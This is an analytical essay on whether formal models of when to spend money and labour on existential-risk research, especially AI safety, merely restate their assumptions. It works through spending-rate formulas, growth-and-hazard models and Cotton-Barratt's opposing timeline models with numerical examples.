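# Do formal models of when to do existential-risk research mostly restate their assumptions?

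## What are timing models, and what is the complaint about them?

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) defines existential risks as those that threaten the survival or development of humanity. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are common examples, and much of the recent literature is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers fail to control. People who want to reduce these risks can research them now, or first build up money, skills and organisations that will allow more research later. The risks also differ in timing. The forum overview *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that the risk from asteroids is spread roughly evenly over time, while climate change is likely to do moderate harm soon and perhaps much more in the long term.

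Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so it is hard to choose between early and late work. A funder who spends everything now gives up decades of investment returns and buys research on systems that don't exist yet, but if the funder waits, those systems may arrive before the research is done.

A timing model is a set of equations that uses beliefs about risk, money and research to calculate when effort should be spent. The complaint about these models is that their advice only restates their assumptions in mathematical form.

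### Ord's five considerations

The usual starting point is the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), which has no equations. Ord asked when an hour of labour does most to reduce existential risk, and named five things that change the value of that hour.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that we understand risks less well when they are further off. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Someone who does the same work closer in time to the danger knows more about what form it will take and wastes less effort.

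The other four are reasons to start early. Course setting means finding out that a whole effort is going in the wrong direction and correcting it, which is worth more when more of the work is still to come. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that take little effort to keep up, such as a degree, a better-run organisation or political influence. Making these gains sooner leaves more time to use them. Growth is labour that produces more labour. Money earned now and invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour in two or three decades, and recruiting can multiply labour far more while some people are still easy to recruit. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred later hours, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

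The fifth is serial depth, the one Ord was least certain about. Some research goes in stages, each of which must finish before the next begins, so adding people at the last minute cannot shorten the sequence. It is unclear how early such research must start, but the business examples Ord knew of suggested a couple of years ahead at most.

He concluded that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come in the next decade, and most of the research on specific risks in the decades after that. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the group. He roughly estimated that immediate research on specific risks could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He ended by asking whether quantitative models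 might bring big gains.

Two readers' comments below the essay's forum copy, which was crossposted from the Global Priorities Project, suggest why he might want them. One reader argued for starting research soon: if AI may arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20, then work done now is a larger share of the total if AI comes early. The other replied that whoever picks the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everybody else, so the effects should cancel. The second reader granted that a ten-year deadline is a reason to hurry, but did not think this was the first reader's point.

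Let W be all the safety work that people finish before AI arrives, and let its value rise with W, but ever more slowly. If AI arrives in year 10, an hour of work in year 3 and an hour in year 8 each add one hour to W, so the order makes no difference and the second reader is right. But an hour in year 15 adds nothing, and W is small when AI arrives early, so an extra hour is worth most then. In this respect the first reader is right. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) builds explicit models on this point.

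### The parts of a timing model

A small model in the forum essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* has all the usual parts. Donors, treated as one body, start with a fixed sum. Once a decade they choose how much to spend on safety research, and the rest earns a return. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives at an unknown date. If research spending has reached an unknown required amount by then, humanity survives and the donors gain value equal to the logarithm of the money they have left. Otherwise, everyone dies and the value is zero.

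The parameters are the numbers the user enters. This model has six: the starting capital, the investment return, the median and spread of the research spending required, and the median and spread of the date of AGI. The last two describe an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated, very high level of capability.

The structure consists of which quantities the model includes, how they affect each other, and what form each equation takes. In this model, money turns into research instantly and at any scale, and only one extinction event is possible. Both unknowns follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards late dates and large costs. Anyone who disagrees with a parameter can enter a different value, but changing the structure means rewriting the model.

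A timing model produces a spending schedule, which is the share of the available money or labour to use each year. If the median AGI date is around 2050, the best schedule peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the best schedule spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is a decade away, the best schedule spends 5% a year for ten years, then 1 to 2% a year if AGI has still not come.

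Other timing models include further quantities. One is the discount rate, δ, the yearly rate at which later results count for less. Economists often discount for impatience, but this literature does so mostly because a catastrophe, or other people's work, may make later results useless. At δ = 2% a year, a result 35 years away counts for half. The forum essay *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* explains that a higher δ means a funder should spend more now. A related quantity is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, and later results lose weight exactly as they would under a discount rate of the same size.

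Nearly every model assumes diminishing returns: each further unit of spending or labour achieves less than the one before. In the simplest spending model, the curvature θ sets how fast returns diminish. At θ = 1, value grows with the logarithm of spending, so going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. With a higher θ, the second increase adds less than the first. Larger models, such as the one in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), also track preparedness, a single number for how ready the safety field would be if advanced AI arrived now.

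### Three versions of the complaint

No critic seems to have published the full complaint against these particular models. Parts of it appear in asides and forum comments, often by the people who build the models. These parts make three different charges, and answering one does not answer the others.

The broadest complaint is that a model can only return what its user put in, because the premises of any valid deduction already contain its conclusion. This is true but not an objection, because people don't see everything their beliefs imply, and a deduction can show them something they had missed.

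Ord is himself an example. He had come to think that AI was too close for him to write another book. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) combined two beliefs he already held, that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of transforming the world within five years. On those figures, the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by a fifth, a good deal less than he had supposed. A reader who had heard the talk version called its core premise obvious, but found that spelling out the implications was clarifying enough to speed up a major life decision.

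Thorstad's paper has a more surprising case, about how much risk reduction is worth rather than when to do it. Thorstad argues that, across a range of models, high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, although writers who hold that view often cite such estimates in support. In the simplest version, suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected total, counting this century, is v/r. An effort that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r, or f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Someone who puts the risk at 50% a century should therefore value the same proportional cut no more than someone who puts it at 1%. This result requires the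 risk to stay constant. Someone who expects high risk now and low risk later can avoid it, but their argument then depends on that belief about later centuries.

A narrower complaint, and a more damaging one where it holds, is that a single chosen assumption fixes the direction of the advice. The result then restates the assumption, because anyone who grants the assumption has already granted the result. The clearest example of someone worrying about this in a timing model comes from a modeller. In an earlier draft of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, money left over after AGI had no value, and donors only minimised the chance of extinction. The author feared that this had "trivialized the question", because donors with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on reducing the risk. The published model therefore has donors also value the logarithm of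 leftover money.

People who make the remaining complaint accept that the deduction is sound and even interesting, but object that the output is only as certain as the guessed inputs. Cotton-Barratt says much of this about his own work. He calls explicit models brittle, says he would hesitate to take his own model's output at face value, and reports that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's might turn a definite preference for one kind of work into a definite preference for the other.

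*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) criticises a related idea, that donors should invest their money and give it away much later, perhaps after a century or more. In the discussion of the post, Bouchard proposes a general principle that when an argument depends on an unknowable number, we should stop or at least slow down, and that we should trust an argument less the more such numbers it needs. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out every timing model. It would also rule out the informal arguments, including Ord's, because "wait until we know more" depends on how fast knowledge improves and how soon the danger comes, and these numbers are no better known when they are left unstated.

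### The defence, and a way to test it

Defenders generally do not claim that the outputs are right. Philip Trammell, the economics researcher who originated the idea of patient philanthropy, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that nothing in one of his own formal posts was specific enough to settle any particular case. He hoped only that it would help people who know such a case to start thinking it through. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York takes a similar line in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, which responds to a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones about how much to spend, not when. Lashkari notes huge uncertainty about the parameters but praises the transparent assumptions and urges colleagues not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

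This modest defence combines three separate claims. The first is that a model exposes cruxes, meaning beliefs that would change the advice if they changed. Cotton-Barratt draws this lesson from the spread in his colleagues' estimates. The answer depends on a few numbers that have had little attention, so he concludes that somebody should work on them. The second claim is that a model catches inconsistencies and errors of intuition. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* relies on this claim, arguing that people reason badly about compound growth and that a calculation can at least rule out that kind of mistake. The third is that a model gives the size of an effect, while a verbal argument gives only its direction.

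Guessed inputs weaken some of these claims more than others. A magnitude calculated from guesses is itself a guess, but we can learn that the advice depends on the ratio of two quantities without knowing what the ratio is.

We can test whether a result restates a model's assumptions by asking three questions. First, does the result depend on several assumptions together? If one is enough, the rest of the model isn't needed to produce it. Second, could the same equations give a result in the opposite direction with other plausible numbers? Third, does the result still hold if the model's structure changes? The third test is weak on its own, because an obvious result will hold under almost any structure.

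The small model above shows how the answers can differ. Its advice on whether to start research now could have gone either way. When a commenter asked about labour instead of money, the author entered a 20% yearly return on recruiting and training, kept the median date of AGI at 2050, and found that the best schedule was to do no direct research until 2050. So that advice depends on a growth rate as well as a timeline. The headline result, that shorter timelines call for faster spending, held in both the draft and the published model, but the essay describes no case in which it reverses, and most people would have guessed it. The surprising result, that spending never exceeds 5% a year even when AGI is probably a decade away, did not hold in both. In the draft, donors spent a much larger share every decade, and under some conditions everything they had left.

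## When does a result merely repeat one of its inputs?

The simplest spending model has one funder, one fund and no deadline. Money in the fund earns a return r, the funder discounts later results at δ, and the benefit of each extra dollar spent diminishes with curvature θ. If the funder spends c in a year, one more dollar that year is worth c^(−θ). At θ = 1, doubling the year's spending halves the value of an extra dollar, and at θ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

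On the best schedule, the funder cannot gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. Keeping a dollar for a year increases it by r and reduces the value of what it buys by δ, so waiting gains r − δ. That gain disappears only if spending grows, because an extra dollar then does less good in later years. If spending grows at rate g, the value of an extra dollar falls at rate θ × g. This offsets the gain from waiting when θ × g = r − δ, so spending should grow at (r − δ)/θ a year.

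The funder faces the same problem every year with a different sum of money, so the best share to spend, s, stays constant. The fund then grows at r − s, and spending grows with it. Setting r − s equal to (r − δ)/θ gives:

s = [δ + (θ − 1)r]/θ

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, proves the same formula for a household that pays for its own consumption, which is mathematically the same problem as a lone funder's. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces the result to Ramsey in 1928. With δ = 2%, it gives these shares:

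| Curvature θ | Best yearly share at r = 5% | Best yearly share at r = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none exists | none exists |
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 3.67% |

When θ = 1, meaning that value is logarithmic, the return drops out and the best spending share equals the discount rate, δ. The complaint is right in this case, because a discount rate of 2% gives a spending share of 2%. Anyone who accepts logarithmic value but disputes the answer has to dispute δ, as climate economists have done for years, and the model doesn't help settle that dispute.

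At θ = 0.5, the balance condition requires spending to grow by 6% a year forever, which is impossible because the fund earns only 5%. Spending any constant share of the fund each year is worse than spending a smaller share, but never spending anything is worst of all, so no best schedule exists. At these values of r and δ, this happens whenever θ is 0.6 or lower. The result isn't usable advice. It arises because the model has no end date, and a funder who had to finish within a century would have a best schedule at any θ.

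### What the formula adds

The last column of the table is harder to guess from the inputs. A higher return makes the funder richer, which is a reason to spend more now, but it also makes waiting more profitable, which is a reason to spend less now. The first effect is stronger when θ is above 1, the second is stronger when θ is below 1, and they cancel when θ = 1. Two funders who agree that returns have risen can therefore draw opposite conclusions about spending now, and the formula shows that their disagreement is about θ.

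The model also implies that even a patient funder should sometimes spend now rather than wait. If δ is zero, so that results in a thousand years count as much as results today, a funder with θ = 1.5 and a 5% return should spend about 1.7% a year.

Even at θ = 1, the model can give the loss from spending at the wrong rate, which its inputs don't show directly. Suppose a funder should spend 2% a year but has to spend 5%. By Trammell's formula for this case, spending 5% is as bad as losing 44% of the fund on the first day. Few people would guess a number that large, though it is only as reliable as the 2% estimate.

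The rule "spend δ" also fails when other people fund the same cause. Trammell (2020) had already asked how a patient donor should allow for funders with different discount rates, in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*. The 2024 paper models a game between two such funders. In one example, they have equal sums and θ = 1, and one discounts at 5% and the other at 2%. Alone, the patient funder would spend 2% a year from the start. In the equilibrium Trammell singles out, the patient funder spends nothing for about 17 years, while the other spends everything. The early years already have plenty of money, so the patient funder gains more by saving. The impatient funder can foresee this and so spends even faster.

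The game has other equilibria, and Trammell prefers this one because it is the only one that matches what the funders would do if the game had a fixed but very distant end. This equilibrium also makes a compulsory minimum spending rate more harmful. As the patient funder's share of the total money shrinks towards zero, such a minimum becomes almost as bad as losing the whole fund.

Whether a result merely repeats an input depends on the question as well as on the model. With the same one-line utility function, the result for a single funder restates an input, while the result for two funders is a surprising schedule.

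### Putting a price on leftover money

Michael Dickens ran into this problem in the small AGI model described earlier, so he made the donors value leftover money as well as survival.

A one-step version shows the effect of the change. Suppose that donors have $100 million and can spend $50 million for an 80% chance of survival or $60 million for an 82% chance. Under the draft's goal of survival alone, they spend the extra $10 million, and they would do so for any gain in safety, however small. Under the revised goal, with the remaining money counted in millions of dollars, the first option is worth 0.80 × ln 50, or 3.13, and the second is worth 0.82 × ln 40, or 3.02, so they keep the extra $10 million and accept the higher risk.

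A commenter on the essay objected to this trade. The commenter argued that if a friendly AGI could handle all later dangers, the survivors would have a future of astronomical value, and slightly more or less leftover capital would hardly affect it. Donors should therefore follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule and maximise the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, as they did in the draft. Dickens replied that he had no well-formed view of the world after AGI. He said he had changed the donors' goal because reaching the same conclusion under a different goal was a stronger result, even if the new model was no more accurate.

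The commenter then proposed splitting the money in advance between AI safety and other causes, with each part spent at its own rate. It seemed odd to the commenter that donors in the model could fund only safety before AGI but anything afterwards. Dickens agreed that this was unrealistic. He had allowed only one use of money before AGI to keep the model tractable, and he mainly wanted to know whether AI timelines affect the choice between giving now and giving later.

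He also simplified other parts of the model to make it solvable. Donors choose once a decade because his optimisation software could not have handled yearly choices, and the model ignores everything after two centuries for the same reason. He had earlier spent some time on models in which the risk of extinction recurs in every period, but had not managed to solve them.

The logarithm adds another assumption that neither of them discussed. Extinction has a value of zero, and so does survival with one unit of money left, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The choice of unit therefore decides how much better survival is than extinction. If the donors in the example count in dollars instead of millions of dollars, the options are worth 14.18 and 14.35, and the donors should now spend the extra $10 million, even though only the unit has changed.

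The commenter's objection and the problem of units are the same problem. Someone has to decide how much survival is worth compared with money, and using the logarithm sets that figure without an argument for it. The figure affects how much the donors hold back, and therefore the 5% ceiling on yearly spending, which only the revised model produced. Dickens avoided a restatement by adding an assumption, which a modeler can always do. The result then depends on more inputs, but it is better supported only if there is a reason to believe the new one.

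### Two assumptions about safety research

The most prominent charge that a result merely repeats an input concerns a model of economic growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) asks whether faster growth makes humanity more or less likely to survive. If growth eventually brings safety, slowing it to allow more time for research may be dangerous.

People in the model divide their labour between ordinary consumption and safety, and between producing goods and doing research. Writing C for total consumption and S for total safety goods, which include laboratory protection and arms treaties, the hazard is:

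hazard = k × C^ε/S^β

Here k is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β how strongly safety goods lower it. If both C and S double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε − β).

In the simplest case, society always devotes the same shares of its labour to safety. If β is larger than ε, the hazard falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If the two are equal, the hazard settles at a constant level and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If β is smaller, the hazard grows without limit. The long-run result therefore comes close to restating the assumption about how β compares with ε.

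Thorstad made the charge in a reply to a reader of his paper on the time of perils, the idea that humanity faces high risk now and low risk later. His impression was that two assumptions drive Aschenbrenner's conclusions: safety research makes risk fall exponentially, and it does so fast enough. He granted that Aschenbrenner supplies a mechanism for the exponential fall, but said the speed is simply a condition in the theorem, and if it fails, "we're toast". He also thought that removing population growth would make little difference to the long-run results, but he had not checked this and invited someone else to.

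When the shares of labour are fixed, the hazard in Aschenbrenner's first proposition changes at a yearly rate of (ε − β)(g + n), where n is population growth and g is the growth of consumption per person. In this model g is a multiple of n, because each new idea is harder to find and only a growing number of researchers can keep ideas growing exponentially. If n = 0, then g is also 0 and the hazard no longer falls exponentially.

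Without population growth, technology still improves, but more slowly. Suppose C and S both increase in proportion to time, which the model allows, and β exceeds ε by 0.5. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/√t. The total hazard over T years grows in proportion to √T, without limit, so the probability of surviving indefinitely is zero. If the population grows by even 0.1% a year, with the same β and ε, the total stays finite and indefinite survival is possible.

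Thorstad's impression about population growth is therefore wrong in this case. But his broader suspicion gains support, because the hopeful result also depends on the assumption that the population grows forever, which few readers would think to question.

The model is more interesting when society chooses how much labour to put into safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and value staying alive more, so they move labour into safety. If ε is moderately larger than β, the hazard can then rise for a time and later fall towards zero, whereas it would grow without limit if the labour shares were fixed. If ε is far larger than β and research gets harder quickly, nothing prevents an eventual catastrophe.

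This result depends on ε, β, the difficulty of research and how fast the value of extra consumption falls, so Thorstad's count of two assumptions is too low here. Other values of these parameters reverse it. The result also holds for people who care little about the distant future, which most readers would not expect.

All of this still relies on the hazard equation, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says Aschenbrenner and Trammell "postulated". That paper uses two milder forms instead. In one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds a fixed amount to it. In the other, the hazard can never exceed a ceiling. The strength of safety work, β, describes how productive safety research is in units of hazard, and Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this.

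### The rewritten growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rewrote Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, under the same title. Their new model has no safety research in it and begins with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 1% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the probability of surviving it is 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the probability is 78%. Speed therefore helps if later stages are safe enough for humanity to survive, and otherwise makes no difference to the final outcome.

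This is sound, but it follows from the assumption that risk builds up with time spent at each level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves, in which technology multiplies the hazard and safety measures that don't depend on technology reduce it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and humanity survives with a probability of about 14%. If technology grows with (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and survival is impossible, because safety does not speed up along with technology.

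In their main model, a government chooses how much potential consumption to give up for safety. Consumption is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β. Both exponents are positive, and the paper requires β to be larger than α.

That requirement plays much of the role that Thorstad's two assumptions played before. Suppose the government holds consumption constant while technology improves. Then x has to fall in proportion to 1/A, and the hazard changes in proportion to A^(α − β). Technology in this model grows exponentially, so the hazard falls exponentially whenever β is larger than α. If β were smaller, the hazard would rise even with consumption held constant, and people would have to grow steadily poorer to stay safe. The model therefore still assumes that danger can be outpaced, though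 by regulation rather than research.

In a footnote, the two authors say they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. They are right that it no longer requires safety research to be productive. It also no longer depends on a growing population, because technology grows on its own. An appendix gives versions without this hazard equation. The model also shows, beyond what the hazard equation contains, that a government with any discount rate may accept dangerous technologies while people are poor and restrict them once people are rich, so the hazard rises and then falls. The government may also tighten its rules today because it expects faster growth later, as a richer future is worth more effort to protect.

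In the abstract of the newer text, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more careful about speed. They write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Gan, who cites a 2026 version, says this claim rests on a distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that builds up with progress. The second kind comes from developing a new technology at all, and hurrying may make it worse.

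An example shows how much of the claim comes from the assumptions. Suppose a dangerous stretch of technology takes 100 years to cross at today's speed, and call that speed 1. Existing technology carries a hazard of 0.5% a year. New experiments add another 0.5% a year at today's speed, and this hazard grows with the square of the speed v. Crossing takes 100/v years, so the total hazard is 0.5/v + 0.5v, which is lowest at v = 1. If experiments are four times as dangerous, the total is 0.5/v + 2v and the safest speed is half of today's, while if they are a quarter as dangerous, it is twice today's.

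In every version, the safest speed is above zero, because if technology never advances and any hazard remains, catastrophe is certain. This result therefore restates the assumption that some danger already exists and never goes away by itself. Whether the safest speed is high depends on how dangerous experiments are compared with existing technology, and on how sharply haste increases their danger.

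### When readers take the assumptions as facts

In *Chameleons*, the Stanford finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have only a dubious connection to reality but people apply its conclusions to the real economy with too little criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes him as saying that a chameleon starts as a "bookshelf model", whose terms sound related to the real world and whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers would dismiss them out of hand. Pfleiderer partly blames the mistaken notion that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions.

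Dickens was cautious about his model. He listed its assumptions, explained which ones he had made for tractability, and said outright that the model was not correct. Some readers of the growth model have been less cautious. When Aschenbrenner's draft first circulated, a commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* worried that others were treating it as "a strong update". The commenter thought it was a simple model that probably shouldn't change anyone's beliefs very much.

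2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, draws a much stronger conclusion from the December 2025 text. It says that slowing technological progress usually raises the total probability of civilisational failure wherever danger already exists, calls this "structural logic", and advises companies to speed up in unstable markets. Yet it also reproduces a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth increases the risk from experiments if that risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation. In the example above, the same equations that rule out stagnation also imply that a society whose experiments are four times as dangerous would raise its chance of survival from about 8% to about 14% by halving its speed.

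## Why can the same estimates give opposite advice?

Two models can give opposite advice from the same estimates because they connect the estimates differently. In the clearest example, Cotton-Barratt in 2015 compared safety work that assumes roughly human-level AI will arrive within 20 years with work that assumes it will arrive in the following five decades. If AI is coming soon, researchers should look for technical solutions straight away, and perhaps guess what kind of AI it will be so that they solve at least some cases. If it is decades off, they have time to persuade others to take up careers in AI safety.

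He asked in which scenario a little extra work would do more good. With his colleagues' estimates, one of his models favoured the early scenario and the other favoured the later one.

### Two models of one choice

In both models, an extra unit of work on a scenario is worth p, the probability that the scenario happens, times the chance that the extra unit solves the problem. The problem's difficulty is uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. The value of an extra unit is then proportional to 1/r, as in the simplest spending model at θ = 1. Here r is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer.

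The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. It also includes a factor n for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which allows for the nearsightedness that Ord described. With S for the early scenario and L for the later one, the value of extra work on S compared with L is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the report, estimated each of these ratios. Their median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. By these estimates, extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though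 the early scenario is much less likely.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work. The total work done on each problem grows exponentially, so raising today's total by 1% makes every later total 1% higher. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work and the total doubles every five years. In 20 years it will be 1,600, or 1,616 if somebody adds one researcher-year today. In 50 years it will be 102,400, or 103,424 with the addition. Both gains are 1%, so they are worth the same when value depends on the logarithm of total work. In the first model, the addition would still be only one researcher-year at either date, so it would be worth about 64 times as much with a 20-year deadline as with a 50-year one.

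In the second model, the deadline therefore makes no difference. What counts is how large the extra unit is compared with h, the work that people have already done:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work so far. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so extra work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the earlier one (1 / 0.66 ≈ 1.5).

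### Where the reversal comes from

Both models use the same probability ratio and logarithm, but at the median estimates the first multiplies the ratio by 15 and the second by 3. The first favours the early scenario if it is more than a fifteenth as likely as the later one, while the second requires it to be more than a third as likely. The models therefore give opposite advice only to people who think that, if AI arrives within 70 years, the chance of its arriving in the first 20 is between 6% and 25%. The colleagues' median ratio implies 18%, which is in this range. Someone who kept the other medians but put this chance at 40% would get the same advice from both models.

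Part of the gap arises because Cotton-Barratt leaves the factor n out of the second model without explaining why. The omission is defensible, because most of the benefit in that model comes from the later work that today's work attracts, which people will do when they can see the danger better. But if we put the factor of 1.5 back in, the second model gives 0.99, and the two scenarios are worth the same.

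The logarithm matters too. Cotton-Barratt says in his appendix that it was doing "quite a bit of work", and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially. We can see how much by trying other values of θ, while still assuming that the later problem gets ten times as much work. The first model then gives 0.33 × 10^θ and the second gives 0.66 × 10^(θ − 1):

| Curvature θ | First model | Second model |
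|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 33 | 6.6 |

Numbers above 1 mean the early scenario is better. The second model gives that result once θ exceeds about 1.18, only slightly above the value for logarithmic returns. Above that threshold, adding 1% to a large total is worth less than adding 1% to a small one, by enough to make the early scenario better in both models.

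The answer varies more with the colleagues' estimates than with the choice of model. Switching models changes it by a factor of five. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest, and the second ranges from 0.17 to 17. Perhaps no single colleague gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, and Cotton-Barratt does not say who gave which.

A less extreme check keeps the probability ratio at 0.22 and pairs each of the five estimates of relevance with each of the five estimates of total work. In the first model, 19 of the 25 pairs favour the early scenario. Five of the six exceptions use the same estimate, that the later problem will receive only 1.4 times as much work. In the second model, three of the five estimates of past work favour the later scenario. The reversal is therefore fairly typical of the colleagues' views, but someone with an unusual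 view about future work can avoid it.

Cotton-Barratt had chosen models that err in opposite directions, and he thought the truth lay between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that work on the later scenario is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts. He also tentatively concluded that people should give more attention to the early scenario, but he did not treat the models as conclusive evidence that it was the better target.

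He supported the weak recommendation with an argument that doesn't depend on a model. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, so too few people will volunteer. He acknowledged that people also like their worries to be close and concrete, which pushes the other way, but he thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger.

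The conclusion about similar value is the safest, since even a factor of 153 is only about two orders of magnitude. But it does little to help a funder, because someone who believed the figure of 153 would have no reason to spend anything on the later scenario. The weak recommendation depends on the first model being closer to the truth than the second, which is a claim about how research fields grow. Both models also assume that work on one scenario doesn't help with the other. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption unrealistic and was not sure which way it shifted the answer.

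### One funder or several

Cook and Corlouer's larger model treats all the money set aside for AI risk as one fund. Its owner decides how much to spend each year on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers. They concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%.

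Trammell thought a model of roughly this kind was on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, as long as that person's choices don't change how AI developers and others behave. Someone who controls only part of the budget also has to consider what other funders are doing and how they will react. That makes the problem a game, and games quickly become too hard to solve as modellers add detail. Trammell had used a simple game, like the one in which a patient funder spends nothing for about 17 years, and he said this partly explained why his conclusions differed. He allowed that assuming one big actor might be close enough for AI safety, and did not claim that the game was the better guide.

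Tristan Cook called this a fair point. He said the project began with funding to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), an area with pretty much one large funder. The published results are about existential risk from AI, which fits the assumption less well. He still thought the assumption worked well enough, because the funders share a goal and he guessed that their safety work does not do much to change how AI companies behave.

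Even when funders share a goal, the best spending rate for the group may not be the best rate for each funder. Suppose that funders have $100 million between them and that the best total to spend this year is $10 million. One funder, which holds $10 million of the money, reads that funders should spend 10%. If the others spend 3% of their $90 million, they contribute $2.7 million, and this funder would have to spend $7.3 million, 73% of its own money, to reach the best total. If the others spend 15%, they contribute $13.5 million, and this funder should spend nothing.

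The estimates and the goal are the same in both cases, yet the advice to this funder ranges from 0% to 73%. The example covers only one year, and a funder who spent 73% would have little left for the next. It also leaves out how other funders react. If they cut their spending whenever this funder spends more, even 73% will not reach the target. A single-funder model can show that a community's total spending is too low, but a member needs to know what the others will do before acting on that.

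### Research by outsiders and by AI systems

Cook and Corlouer expected their model's largest weakness to be how it treats safety research that the funders do not pay for, such as work in universities, especially for people who think AI is far away. The model does not represent this research separately, so they suggest two substitutes. Users can let the stock of research grow on its own in proportion to its size, but this growth compounds until the stock is unrealistically large. Or they can raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem first, which is also unrealistic because the funder gets no advance warning of the solution.

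A higher discount rate favours early spending. So does research that grows by itself, because it is worth more the sooner it starts. Real outside research could favour either early or late spending.

Cook and Corlouer wrote that, as a first approximation, funders can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that their own schedule does not matter if there is a lot. In the important case in between, outside research can favor either saving or spending now. In their model, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases, so an extra unit of preparedness helps most when that chance is 50%, adding about five times as much as it would at 5% or 95%. If outsiders raise the chance from 5% to 50% over the next decade, the funders' later money becomes more valuable, which is a reason to save. If they raise it from 50% to 95%, later money becomes less valuable,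 which is a reason to spend now.

The model also leaves out any effect of AI capability on the speed of safety research. Cook and Corlouer recognized that AI assistants might speed up this research, and that heavy spending on safety might draw attention to AI and so speed up capabilities. On balance, they did not expect the omission to have a large effect. Users who disagreed could enter high returns to research during the model's "fire alarm", a last period in which funders know that AGI is close and spend quickly. But the main results include no fire alarm spending, and Trammell found a mistake in how the model values it.

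They wrote this in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. AI systems have since become common tools in AI research, and a simple version of the model shows that their effect on timing need not be small. In the default settings, a year's research is proportional to that year's spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending produces 23% more research. Suppose that in the last years before AGI, AI assistance multiplies the research from any amount of spending by k. If we ignore interest and count every unit of research as equally useful, a funder should spend k^(1/0.7) times as much in an assisted year as in an unassisted one. That is 2.7 times as much if k is 2, and 27 times if k is 10.

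This assumes the assisted years will definitely come before AGI. If the chance is 50%, the funder should halve k, so an AI system that doubles research output gives no reason to save.

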